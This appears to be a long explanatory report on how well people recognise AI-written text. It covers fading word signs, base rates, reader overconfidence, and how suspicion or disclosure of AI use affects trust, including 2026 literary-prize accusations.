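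Kosch and colleagues found less convergence than Sourati and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things, so both results could be right. In the Kosch study, the vocabulary of CHI papers became more varied after 2022. The papers shared slightly more phrases from 2021 to 2025, but that rise began before ChatGPT and had disappeared by 2026. The evidence that people adopt chatbots' habits is strongest for individual words.

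This kind of change also weakens a sign slowly. If a word is three times as common in machine text as in human text, and people start using it 44% more often, it is still about twice as common in machine text. A new model version, however, can remove the difference at once.

### Writers avoid what looks suspicious

"Delve" is the best-documented case of a sign that became famous and then faded. For *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the scientific publisher MDPI for 80 words and phrases associated with AI. Thirty of them became less common in 2025. For four of the words, the table shows the share of articles that contained each one.

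| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscore | 0.7% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

In abstracts on the preprint server arXiv, "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had singled out such words as typical of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, think that this bad publicity caused the decline. Others had attributed it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, but Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have taken longer to affect papers. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses unusually often, kept rising, and they suggest that it is too ordinary to make anyone suspicious.

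Publicity cannot fully explain the decline of "delve", because "underscore" was also on the well-known lists and kept rising. The models changed too. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than its predecessors. Their podcast data still offer some support for the idea that people avoided the word. By the end of the study, people in a mixed sample of podcasts were using "delve" 35% less than estimated for a world without ChatGPT. A new model could explain why speakers stopped picking up the word, but it is less clear why it would make them use the word less than before.

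Evidence that people avoid other signs is mostly anecdotal. Druck told Franzen about a writer who joked about adding imperfections on purpose and a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide. Graphite has not studied how common this is.

Avoidance does not always make a sign less reliable. If a dash appears in 60% of machine texts and 20% of human ones, and half of the writers in each group delete their dashes, the figures become 30% and 10%. A dash is then as strong evidence as before, but readers see it half as often. It becomes weaker evidence if people who use chatbots are more likely to delete it, and they have more reason to. Avoiding a sign is also easy. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid four suspicious words, it used them much less but did not drop them entirely.

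### A thousand posts

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 posts on a website are machine text. A sign appears in 60% of the machine posts and 20% of the human ones. A reader who flags every post with the sign will flag 180 machine posts and 140 human ones, so 56% of the flagged posts are machine text.

Then the developer updates the model, and the sign appears in only 2% of machine posts. The reader still wrongly flags the same 140 human posts but now flags just 6 machine posts, so machine text makes up 4% of the 146 flagged posts. If half of the machine posts still came from the old version, that share would be 40%, so a reader might notice only a gradual decline.

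As with the hundred emails, the answer also depends on the base rate. The table shows what share of flagged posts are machine text at four base rates. The last column assumes that people start using the sign twice as often while the developer changes nothing.

| Machine posts per 1,000 | Before the update | After the update | No update, but human use doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
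| 100 | 25% | 1% | 14% |
| 300 | 56% | 4% | 39% |
| 800 | 92% | 29% | 86% |

Pew's figures suggest how common AI text might be in real settings. In early 2026 its detector flagged about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov sites and 9% on .com sites. Even the 1% may be too high, since the detector flagged 0.2 to 0.6% of .edu and .gov pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A rule that works tolerably on recent commercial pages would therefore be wrong about almost every page it flagged on a government site.

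With the update, the sign has become evidence of a human writer. Most flagged posts would be machine text only if machines had written more than about 909 of the 1,000 posts. Reversing the rule helps little. A reader who flagged every post without the sign would flag 854, and 34% of those would be machine text, barely more than the 30% in the whole collection.

### What a published list is worth

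A list of signs describes how particular models wrote at a particular time. To use one properly, a reader needs to know which models and what kind of writing it covers, when someone last checked it, and how often each sign appears in human text. Popular lists usually leave out this information.

Even a carefully made list of signs goes out of date quickly. Kosch and colleagues searched CHI papers for 17 words that other researchers had identified as typical of AI. Eleven were more than twice as common in 2024 as in 2021 and 2022, but by 2026 only six were still at least twice as common. Less visible signs, such as the lexical richness that El Attar and colleagues measured, may last longer, because writers and developers can easily remove signs that readers can easily learn from a list.

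An old list of signs can still be useful for texts from the same period. In CHI papers, "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2026. The word is still a reason to suspect that a chatbot helped with a 2024 paper, but in a 2026 paper it is no stronger evidence than it was before ChatGPT.

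## Do mistaken signs make people overconfident?

A reader may keep relying on a sign such as the word "delve" after it no longer helps identify AI writing, and feel just as confident. Researchers measure overconfidence in several ways, which can give different results for the same person.

### Three measures and a score

Suppose a reader judges 20 texts as human or machine-written, says she is 90% sure each time, and gets 11 right. The simplest measure of overconfidence compares her average confidence with her accuracy, which is 55%, so she is 35 points too confident. A researcher could also ask how she ranks against other people. If most of them got nine right, she could correctly say she did better than most and still be overconfident by the first measure. A third measure is whether she is right more often when she is more confident. Because she gives the same figure for every text, her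 confidence doesn't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones.

These measures can give opposite results. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Moore and Healy in which people overestimated their scores on hard quizzes but underrated themselves compared with others. On easy quizzes they did the reverse.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts, combines average confidence and the value of feeling surer in one number. For each text, take the probability $p$ that the reader gave to her own answer, and let $o$ be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of the squared differences over all $N$ texts:

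$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The reader is 90% confident in every answer, so each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Eleven right and nine wrong answers add up to 7.40, and dividing by 20 gives 0.37. Someone who says "50%" about every text gets 0.25 without reading any of them. The reader scored worse than that despite sorting the texts slightly better than chance, because squaring the errors heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

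If she had said 55% every time, she would have been perfectly calibrated, but her score would have been 0.2475, hardly better than 0.25. To do better, she would need to know which of her answers were more likely to be right. Suppose she got the same 11 right, but was 80% sure about five texts and got four of those right, and was 50% sure about the rest. Her score would be about 0.23.

Twenty texts are enough to show overconfidence this large, because a reader whose true accuracy was 90% would get 11 or fewer correct in only about 1 in 17,000 such tests.

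### Wrong when surest

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 native speakers of Czech, most of them young and university-educated. The texts came from a collection of many kinds of Czech, including fiction, blogs and transcribed speech. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text and asked it to continue in the same style. They then took a passage of about 100 words from the model's continuation and another from the author's, which produced 672 pairs.

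Each participant saw 17 random pairs of passages, shown side by side. They said which passage was easier to read, which one they thought a person had written, and how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 7. One randomly chosen group learned the right answer after every pair, while the other saw their results only at the end.

The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%. In the feedback group, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each trial, while the other group did not improve. But feedback made no difference to people who judged freelancers' profiles in a study by Jakesch and colleagues.

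Average confidence was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. Both figures are close to the middle of the scale, and we don't know what probability people meant by "4", so we can't tell whether either group was overconfident on average or calculate a Brier score. Without feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and answers with the top rating were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. With feedback, the most confident answers were right much more often.

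The evidence that confidence was misleading without feedback is stronger than the evidence that feedback made it informative. In Milička and colleagues' statistical model, each step up the confidence scale lowered the odds of a right answer by 13% in the group without feedback, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In the feedback group, each step raised the odds by 9%, but that estimate is not statistically significant.

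Ignorance alone would not make readers' most confident answers their least accurate, because a reader who was only guessing would be right about half the time however confident she felt. To do worse than that when she is confident, she must be following a rule that usually gives the wrong answer, and feel more confident the better a passage fits it.

The Czech participants tended to think that the more readable passage was the human one. But they found the human passage easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, so always following this rule would have given the right answer about 30% of the time. Reversing it would have given the right answer in about 70% of pairs, which is better than the feedback group did. Porter and Machery's readers made a similar mistake with the poems they enjoyed.

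Feedback weakened the belief that the more readable passage is the human one, but did not remove it. Without feedback, participants' odds of a right answer were nearly eight times higher when they found the human passage more readable. With feedback, the odds were still 3.4 times higher, so people kept relying on readability after repeatedly being wrong about it.

Participants without feedback also seemed to expect machine text to be static, carefully prepared and tightly connected, like an official document. This helped when GPT-4o's passage was stiffer than the author's and hurt when it wasn't. Most of these differences in style stopped affecting the feedback group's answers. The correct belief that AI writes grammatically correct text seems to have helped participants without feedback, as those who had agreed with it beforehand did better. It made no difference in the feedback group, whose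 members could find out about the grammar for themselves.

In Milička and colleagues' study, how often people used language models did not predict their accuracy. This may not conflict with the results for practised readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment, because Russell and colleagues chose people who used the models for writing, while Milička and colleagues asked only how often people used them.

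### Teachers

A teacher who is wrongly sure can do more harm than a volunteer in an experiment, because a student may be accused of cheating. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave 89 trainee teachers in Germany four short essays in English, one weak and one strong by school pupils, and one weak and one strong by ChatGPT. The trainees knew that half the essays were machine-written. They correctly identified 45.1% of ChatGPT's essays and 53.7% of the pupils', about what guessing would produce, yet they were on average 77% sure of their answers.

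The researchers then tested 200 experienced teachers, all native speakers of English, with pupils' essays drawn at random from a large collection. The teachers knew only that some of the essays were machine-written. They recognised 73.0% of the pupils' essays but only 37.8% of ChatGPT's. Overall, they were right about 55% of the time but were about 80% sure.

Some of that gap may come from how the researchers asked about confidence. The scale had six steps, from 50% for a guess to 100% for very sure, so a teacher who ticked a middle box without much thought would have reported 70% or 80%. But the teachers' confidence also varied with their verdicts, which can't be due to the scale.

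Most of the experienced teachers seem to have believed that a chatbot would not write a bad essay. They attributed 89% of ChatGPT's weak essays to pupils. The table uses Fleckenstein and colleagues' counts and their estimates of how confidence varied to show how sure the teachers were of each kind of verdict and how often it was right.

| Essay and verdict | Average confidence | Verdicts that were right |
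|---|---|---|
| Weak, "a pupil wrote it" | 83% | 48% |
| Strong, "a pupil wrote it" | 80% | 64% |
| Strong, "AI wrote it" | 77% | 64% |
| Weak, "AI wrote it" | 74% | 39% |

The teachers were surest when they attributed a weak essay to a pupil, but those verdicts were no better than guesses. They were less sure when they attributed a strong essay to AI, although they were right nearly two times in three. The last row covers only 56 verdicts, so its figures are rough.

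The belief that weak essays come from pupils would be right more often in a real classroom than it was in the experiment. Half the weak essays came from ChatGPT because the researchers had asked it for bad ones. Few pupils would ask for a bad essay, though one who wanted to avoid suspicion might.

In an earlier experiment, Waltzer, Cox and colleagues showed 69 American high school teachers and 140 students pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. The teachers identified the ChatGPT essay 70% of the time and the students 62%. According to UC San Diego's news release, *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*, more confident participants did no better than the rest, and the teachers did worse when the student's essay was especially well written. This suggests that the teachers, too, took good writing as a sign of AI.

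Other readers have also been overconfident. The non-experts in Russell and colleagues' experiment were nearly as confident as the experts but did about as well as chance. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people judging product reviews were much more confident than their accuracy justified, and the more confident ones were no more accurate. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite the same result from Gunser and others' 2022 study of literary texts, in which readers recognised 58% of the machine passages and 60% of the human ones.

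### How able do people think they are?

Polls show that Americans are divided over whether they can recognize AI-generated content, and the answers depend on the question. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults whether they could tell if AI or a person had made "pictures, videos and text". *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12% were extremely or very confident, 35% somewhat confident, and 53% not too or not at all confident. About seven weeks later, the polling company Verasight put a similar question to 1,509 US adults. Its report, *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, found that 57% were at least somewhat confident and 34% were not.

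The share of Americans who were confident probably didn't rise by ten points in seven weeks. Verasight let people say they weren't sure, and 10% did. The companies also worded the other answers differently and recruited people in different ways.

The newer surveys disagree even more. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 56% of 1,397 US adults surveyed in March were very or somewhat confident they could tell a real video or recording from an AI fake. Three months later, Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reported on a Malwarebytes survey of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. 85% said they could no longer tell what was real from what AI had made, up from 66% a year before. Malwarebytes sells security software and benefits when people feel unsafe online,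 but that interest doesn't explain the rise as easily, since the company had it in both years.

None of these polls can show that people are overconfident, because the companies did not test anybody. A person who is "somewhat confident" may mean that they are right 60% of the time, which is roughly how often people are right about videos. Most readers do little better than chance with machine text, so the 53% in Pew's survey who had little or no confidence probably judged their ability about right.

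The Nation (2026) reports that most Americans in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, especially those aged 18 to 34, were highly confident that they could identify AI images and videos. The poll then showed them four headshots, two of them stock photographs and two made by a Google model, and 80% of the younger group could identify the AI images only half the time. With only two AI pictures per person, this is weak evidence about anybody's skill, but it suggests that the group was overconfident.

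No poll asked about text alone, so people's confidence in recognizing machine-written text has to be inferred from their answers about a mix of media.

### People who are not sure enough

Xue and colleagues collected all three measures from the same people, which few researchers do. In November 2025 they showed 973 US adults 18 short silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with AI. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. Before they began, they had expected to be right 61.9% of the time, and their average certainty about individual videos was 63.7%. On average, their confidence closely matched their accuracy, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by 12.8 percentile points.

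People's results varied widely around the averages. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to be right 59% of the time and were right about 45% of the time. The highest-scoring quarter expected to be right 64% of the time and were right 82% of the time. They put themselves at the 67th percentile when they were at the 90th.

Part of this pattern is luck. If everyone had been equally good, chance would have given the scores a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 11 percentage points over 18 videos. The actual figure was about 14. Many people in the top group were therefore probably lucky, and their expectation of 64% may have been a fair estimate of their ability. Likewise, many people in the bottom group were probably unlucky, and their expectations may also have been fair. Xue and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who are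 bad at something tend to overrate themselves, but with 18 videos per person it is hard to tell how much of the effect would remain without luck.

The scale may also matter. Participants rated their certainty from 0% to 100%, but someone guessing between two answers has a 50% chance of being right, so a person who marks a pure guess as 10% will look underconfident. Fleckenstein and colleagues' scale started at 50%, which pushes results toward overconfidence. The different scales could account for some of the difference between their teachers and Xue and colleagues' viewers.

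Other research has also found underconfidence. Xue and colleagues cite an experiment by Fatima, Wu and Uzun (2026) with AI-manipulated videos, in which 22.4% of participants were overconfident and 27.6% underconfident.

Confidence seems to be a better guide to accuracy with pictures than with text. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people could recognise AI images that someone might present as legal evidence. Accuracy rose from about 30% when people rated their confidence 2 out of 7 to 82% when they rated it 7, so nearly one in five of the most confident answers was still wrong. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.38 between confidence and accuracy across 1,667 people, meaning that more confident people tended to be more accurate.

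Perhaps people have had better grounds for confidence about pictures than about text, since a sixth finger is good evidence that a machine made a picture, while pleasant clarity is poor evidence of who or what wrote a passage. If so, confidence about pictures should become less reliable as image models stop making such mistakes.

### Why confidence survives mistakes

Readers rarely find out who wrote a text. Milička and colleagues contrast this with swimming. People who can't swim usually know it, because they find out quickly in the water, but hardly anyone has been tested on telling machine text from human text. The woman who decided that a chatbot wrote her colleague's email will probably never ask him, and she faces no consequences if she is wrong.

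People are more likely to find out whether AI made a video than whether it wrote an email about a meeting, because thousands may see the video and somebody may expose it. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 28% of people said they had shared a video and later found out that it was made with AI.

Confidence can fall without feedback, though. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, people became steadily less sure as they worked through the reviews, even as their accuracy rose slightly. Judging one review after another may make people notice how little evidence they have. This may happen less in daily life, where people judge one text at a time and usually without much thought.

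The other mechanism is that people notice mainly the machine text that fits their idea of it. Suppose the woman receives 100 machine-worded emails in a year, and 30 of them have dashes and a stiff tone. She spots those 30. The other 70 read like ordinary emails, so she assumes people wrote them. Her rule missed 70% of the machine emails, but it seems to her never to have failed, because every one she remembers spotting had a dash. People sometimes call this the toupee fallacy, after the man who believes that all toupees look fake because he has never noticed a good one.

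She doesn't learn from her false alarms either. If she wrongly suspects that a chatbot wrote a colleague's email, she counts it as a success. Even the colleague's denial may not change her mind, since someone who had used a chatbot might also deny it.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. The second could explain why the teachers attributed nearly all of ChatGPT's weak essays to pupils, since teachers who have noticed only polished machine essays would have no reason to suspect a clumsy one. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found in an experiment that a warning did not help people see the flaws in deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) by looking more closely. Viewers who never notice the flaws in good fakes will keep thinking that fakes are easy to spot.

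The Czech experiment gives some support to the first mechanism. Missing answers seem to have let people be confident about the wrong passages, but they don't seem to have made people more confident overall, since the group that got answers had almost the same average confidence rating.

### Do the beliefs cause the overconfidence?

In the Czech experiment, feedback weakened mistaken beliefs and improved the match between confidence and accuracy. This does not establish that the beliefs made people overconfident, because the researchers randomly assigned feedback, not beliefs. Feedback gave participants labelled examples and showed them how well they were doing and when a rule had failed. A person who learns that she was wrong about five of the last eight pairs may become more careful without changing her mind about what machine text looks like.

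The belief about readability can't fully explain the overconfidence. In the group without feedback, surer answers were still more often wrong after the statistical model controlled for which passage the participant found more readable and for eight differences in style. People must have had other bad reasons for being sure, or been overconfident regardless of any sign.

The difficulty of the task could instead explain the overconfidence, whatever people believe about machine writing. Moore and Healy's quizzes showed that people tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks. Recognising machine essays is very hard, so teachers would probably overestimate their success even if none of them had heard a rule about grammar or dashes. The comparison between studies fits this explanation fairly well. Average confidence was between 64% and 80% for both the videos and the essays, while accuracy ranged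 from 49% for the trainee teachers to 62% for Xue and colleagues' viewers, and the gap was largest where the task was hardest. Research on faces also supports this explanation, though less clearly. *Is this real?*, a review of studies of how well people detect deepfakes, reports that people in some experiments were right about 60 to 65% of the time and were still overconfident.

Xue and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy and more experience of AI tools were more overconfident, although they also scored better. This is limited evidence that learning signs causes overconfidence, because the study measured AI literacy with self-ratings that focused on detecting AI content. A person who overrates her ability on one question will probably overrate it on the next, so some of the correlation comes from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

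An experiment could answer this by teaching mistaken signs to randomly chosen people. The closest experiments used signs that were meant to be true. In Shulman and colleagues' experiment with health advice, the training that made no difference consisted of tips to look for hedges such as "possibly" and "may" in the same sentence, repetition, and answers that repeated details from the question. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Clark and others (2021) that compared three kinds of short training. One explained which signs were useful and which were misleading, one showed labelled examples with an explanation, and one showed a pair of texts to compare. All three raised scores, but only the labelled examples had a significant effect.

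These experiments measured whether good advice helps. To test whether bad advice makes people overconfident, researchers would have to randomly assign people to three groups, telling one something false (for example, that people write more readably than machines), another something true, and the third nothing. All three would then judge the same texts and rate their confidence, and the researchers would explain the deception afterwards. If the group given the false sign became more confident but no more accurate, and its most confident answers were the least accurate, the false belief would be the cause. If both groups given signs became equally confident, the cause would be having any rule at all, and a true list of signs would carry some of the same risk, especially once the models had changed. If all three groups were equally overconfident, the difficulty of the task would be the better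 explanation, and correcting people's beliefs about dashes and grammar would do little to bring their confidence in line with their accuracy.

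## What does suspicion of AI do to trust in other writers?

Readers seldom find out who wrote a text, so they can go on wrongly suspecting the person who signed it. The woman who mistook her colleague's dash for a chatbot's may trust him a little less from then on. Researchers began measuring such losses of trust before ChatGPT existed.

### The Replicant Effect

In 2019 Jakesch, who later led the study of readers' heuristics, ran three experiments with other researchers on Airbnb hosts' profiles. Participants trusted a host less if they thought AI had written the profile, but only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

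The mixture probably matters because readers can infer something about a person from their use of AI only if other people don't use it. People don't think worse of a colleague for using a spellchecker, since almost everyone uses one. If this explanation is right, trust between writers suffers most while only some people use chatbots, and the loss should shrink if nearly everybody comes to use them. Most of what people now read online is such a mixture.

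Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, cite later studies that found similar losses of trust in chats, online dating and email. In the email study, recipients trusted the sender less after being told that AI had been involved, whereas the woman in the example is guessing.

### Freelancers under suspicion

To study readers' guesses about AI use, Kadoma and colleagues asked Americans to review invented freelance marketing writers, each with a name, a photograph and a press release of 300 to 400 words. Each participant reviewed four freelancers, knowing that the freelancers might have used generative AI. For each freelancer, participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that AI had produced the text, how good the writing was, and how likely they would be to hire the freelancer.

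People wrote all the press releases. To provoke suspicion, the researchers reworked half of them by hand, adding signs that readers wrongly associate with machines, such as long and rare words. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers". Between 35% and 42% of the ratings in each group leaned towards AI, and all of these suspicions were mistaken.

The three experiments had 334, 334 and 272 usable participants. Each compared two groups of freelancers.

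| Freelancers compared | Share suspected of using AI | Was the difference reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Yes, but it appeared mainly in the reworked texts |
| White and Black | 40.2% and 37.2% | No |
| East Asian and White American | 42.0% and 35.1% | Only before allowing for writing style |

The researchers predicted that men would attract more suspicion than women, because people associate men with technology, and that readers would suspect East Asian freelancers of needing help with English. The second prediction got weaker support, because the difference was no longer statistically significant in a fuller analysis.

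In all three experiments, participants gave lower marks to writing they suspected. When they were sure that a person had written the press release, they put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at roughly 70 to 80. When they were sure that AI had written it, the figure was about 40. Kadoma and colleagues had expected women, Black freelancers and East Asian freelancers to pay a higher price than others for the same degree of suspicion. **They found no differences between the groups in quality ratings or in hiring scores.**

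Those comparisons hold the level of suspicion constant, so a group that readers suspect more often could still lose slightly more points overall. If readers suspect 7 more men than women in every 100, and each suspicion lowers a hiring score by at most 40 points, the extra suspicion would lower men's average score by less than 3 points.

A larger problem is that the participants formed their own suspicions, so the experiments can't show that suspicion caused the low scores. Someone who found a press release dull may have concluded that AI wrote it, but would have rated it low anyway. Believing that AI wrote a text can lower its rating by itself, as it did with the poems in Porter and Machery's experiment, but the drop from about 75 to 40 probably reflects both effects. The participants' answers also didn't affect anyone's income.

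### When readers are told

Disclosure differs from suspicion because someone, such as the writer or a publisher who adds a label, tells the reader that AI took part. Researchers can randomly choose which readers are told, which makes the effect of disclosure easier to establish.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises 13 preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosing AI use lowered trust, apparently because it made the work seem less legitimate, whether or not participants already suspected AI. The loss was smaller among people with a favourable view of the technology. People lost more trust when somebody else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. Writers who expect to be found out therefore keep more trust by disclosing, though those who say nothing and escape notice keep the most.

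Labels can also affect trust in the text itself. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People thought a headline was less accurate, and were less willing to share it, when it was labelled "AI-generated", whether it was true or false and even if a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Part of the lost trust came from participants' mistaken assumption that the label meant AI had written the whole headline without supervision.

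The purpose of the writing also matters. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues had 261 people in Japan read texts such as thank-you letters, encyclopedia entries and passages from novels. Participants rated the supposed author, were told an invented percentage of the text that AI had generated or edited, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the researchers had translated and lightly corrected them.

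The higher the stated percentage of AI contribution, the more the author's ratings fell for trustworthiness, warmth, competence and likability. Trust fell more for personal messages, such as letters to friends, than for descriptive writing. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had contributed 10% of it. Competence ratings fell less for personal messages than for descriptive writing, perhaps because readers of an encyclopedia entry care more about what the author knows.

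People who rated their understanding of AI highly were more tolerant of AI help, and some thought it improved the text. Others found the prose "mechanical" once they were told about the help, though the text had not changed since their first reading. In one condition, the researchers said that AI had contributed nothing, and many participants praised the author's skill or sincerity even though GPT-4o had written the text.

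Participants may have guessed that the researchers expected their second ratings to differ from the first. That could have exaggerated the shifts, but it would not easily explain why the shifts grew with the percentage or differed between an apology and a manual.

A woman who suspects her colleague of using a chatbot doesn't have the percentage or highlighted sentences that an AI detector might give her. If he did use a chatbot, she may also resent that he didn't mention it. Writers who disclose AI use can explain what the chatbot did, but they can't answer a suspicion they don't know about.

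### "AI-generated" as an insult

People who say "a machine wrote this" don't always mean it literally. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. An AI model scored how strongly each reviewer alleged that AI had written the book. A person checked 50 of the reviews and agreed with the model on 49.

The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%, but two of these contained no real accusation. Of the other 36, seven gave no evidence, and seven pointed to something concrete, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. The remaining 22 complained mostly about style, thin content or bad writing, which are at best indirect evidence.

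Two reviewers called books published in 2018 and 2019 AI-generated, though ChatGPT didn't exist yet. They must have been using the term for prose they found repetitive or empty. A reviewer of a computer security guide suggested that it was AI slop, badly edited, or written by someone whose first language wasn't English. This reviewer treated the three explanations as interchangeable, and the third repeats the mistake of early detectors, which flagged non-native writers' work as AI-generated.

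Among reviewers who complained strongly that a book was shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about history, gardening or self-help. Some of that gap may be justified, since books about AI may contain more machine-written text. The rest would come from readers who blame AI because it is already on their minds.

Accusations with concrete evidence deserve more attention. Two or more reviewers accused each of eight books, and for four of those books at least one reviewer cited something a shopper could check. One reader of a guide to herbs wrote that the author didn't exist and that some photographs showed the wrong plants. Wrong photographs would matter even if the author were real, because a reader might eat a misidentified plant.

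Several accusations against one book are not enough to show that AI wrote it, since later reviewers may have read the earlier reviews. The study also did not establish whether AI had written any of the books, so even the best-supported accusations remain unconfirmed.

The accusations don't seem to have hurt the books' sales rank. Books with at least one accusation had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, against 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But the study took all its books from bestseller lists, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off them.

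### Accusations in 2026

In May, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for "The Serpent in the Grove". Suspicion began with the story's style. Social media users said that it had features typical of AI writing, and others ran parts of it through detectors, according to Dawn's *Short story contest marred by 'AI allegations'* (2026). The suspicion then spread to Nazir, as some people claimed that the author's photograph looked AI-generated.

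After a review, the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, concluded that AI had not written the winning stories. Its director-general, Farook (2026), reported on 22 June in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation had interviewed all the regional winners and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It did not use detectors, partly because of concerns about giving them unpublished work. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that Nazir became the overall winner eight days later. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that the literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the winners for more than a decade, had meanwhile ended the partnership.

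The foundation was judging its own prize, so it had an interest in the answer. Its confidence in the judges is weak evidence, since experienced readers often fail to recognise machine text. The drafts are much better evidence because, unlike a finished text, they can show a story developing over weeks.

A second prize went through nearly the same thing in the autumn. Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". *The Atlantic* then reported that Pangram, the detector that did very well in the recent tests, had classified the whole story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Associated Press) that the organisers interviewed the author and analysed the metadata of the drafts. On 11 November,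 a month after opening its review, the Caine Prize confirmed the award.

The evidence in this case conflicted. Given Pangram's record, its result was a good reason to hold an inquiry. But that record is an average over other people's writing, whereas the drafts and their metadata are specific to this story. The public still has to trust the organisers' interpretation of that evidence, as it does with the Commonwealth Prize.

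Both writers spent weeks answering the charge. Mutsaka reports that the accusation against Kundizeza led some people to ask whether critics were unfairly targeting Black authors. Kadoma and colleagues did not find that readers suspected Black freelancers more often than White ones, but they tested American names on press releases, a very different setting from an African literary prize. Two cases are also too few to settle the question.

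The third accusation was against Nike, which congratulated the tennis player Jannik Sinner on X on 17 May with a post that ended "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." According to Drucker (2026), in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, an article on Florida International University's news site, social media users accused Nike of using AI because of the dash. The sentence also follows the "it's not just X, it's Y" pattern, which has become more common online since 2023, so some of the accusers may have been reacting to that too.

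Nobody seems to have established whether a chatbot wrote the post. Drucker does not say whether one did or how many people made the accusation, and a university interview about punctuation is a weaker source than the reports on the two prizes. Copywriters punned on "history" and "his story" long before chatbots, so the sentence is weak evidence that a chatbot wrote the post.

Nike has less at stake than Nazir or Kundizeza, because few people choose running shoes based on whether the captions are sincere. Still, accusations of using AI can be popular. Front Office Sports (2026) describes a similar complaint about a post by the Fever, a basketball team. A reply asking the team to stop using AI got 1,200 likes, while the post itself got 689, even though the reply had only 21,000 views and the post had 1.2 million. The likes show that people enjoyed the complaint or agreed with it, but they are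 not evidence of who wrote the post.

### How much suspicion is warranted?

Undisclosed machine text is common, so a reader who never suspected it would often be wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study by Chakrabarty and others of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon. Books in which a detector found a lot of AI text reached high sales ranks, and none disclosed it. Amazon requires publishers to declare AI-generated text, but it did not show shoppers those declarations when *Is This Book AI-Generated?* was written.

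Readers who do not suspect AI can also trust a writer too much. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain wrote paragraphs about political questions. A model then used each writer's paragraph, notes or rating of the question to write another version, which the writer could edit. Other people, who did not know that AI was involved, thought the writers of the AI-assisted versions were clearer, more confident and better informed. The odds that they placed a writer in a higher educational group were also about five times as great for the AI-assisted versions.

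The researchers then tested trust by giving each of 802 readers 20 pence per round and letting them choose how much to send to a paragraph's author. The researchers tripled whatever the reader sent, and the author could return some of it, so readers who sent more expected a fairer return. Readers sent an average of 1.56 pence more to authors with AI-assisted paragraphs. The gap was 0.58 pence when the AI had barely changed how the writer came across and 2.49 pence when it had changed this a lot.

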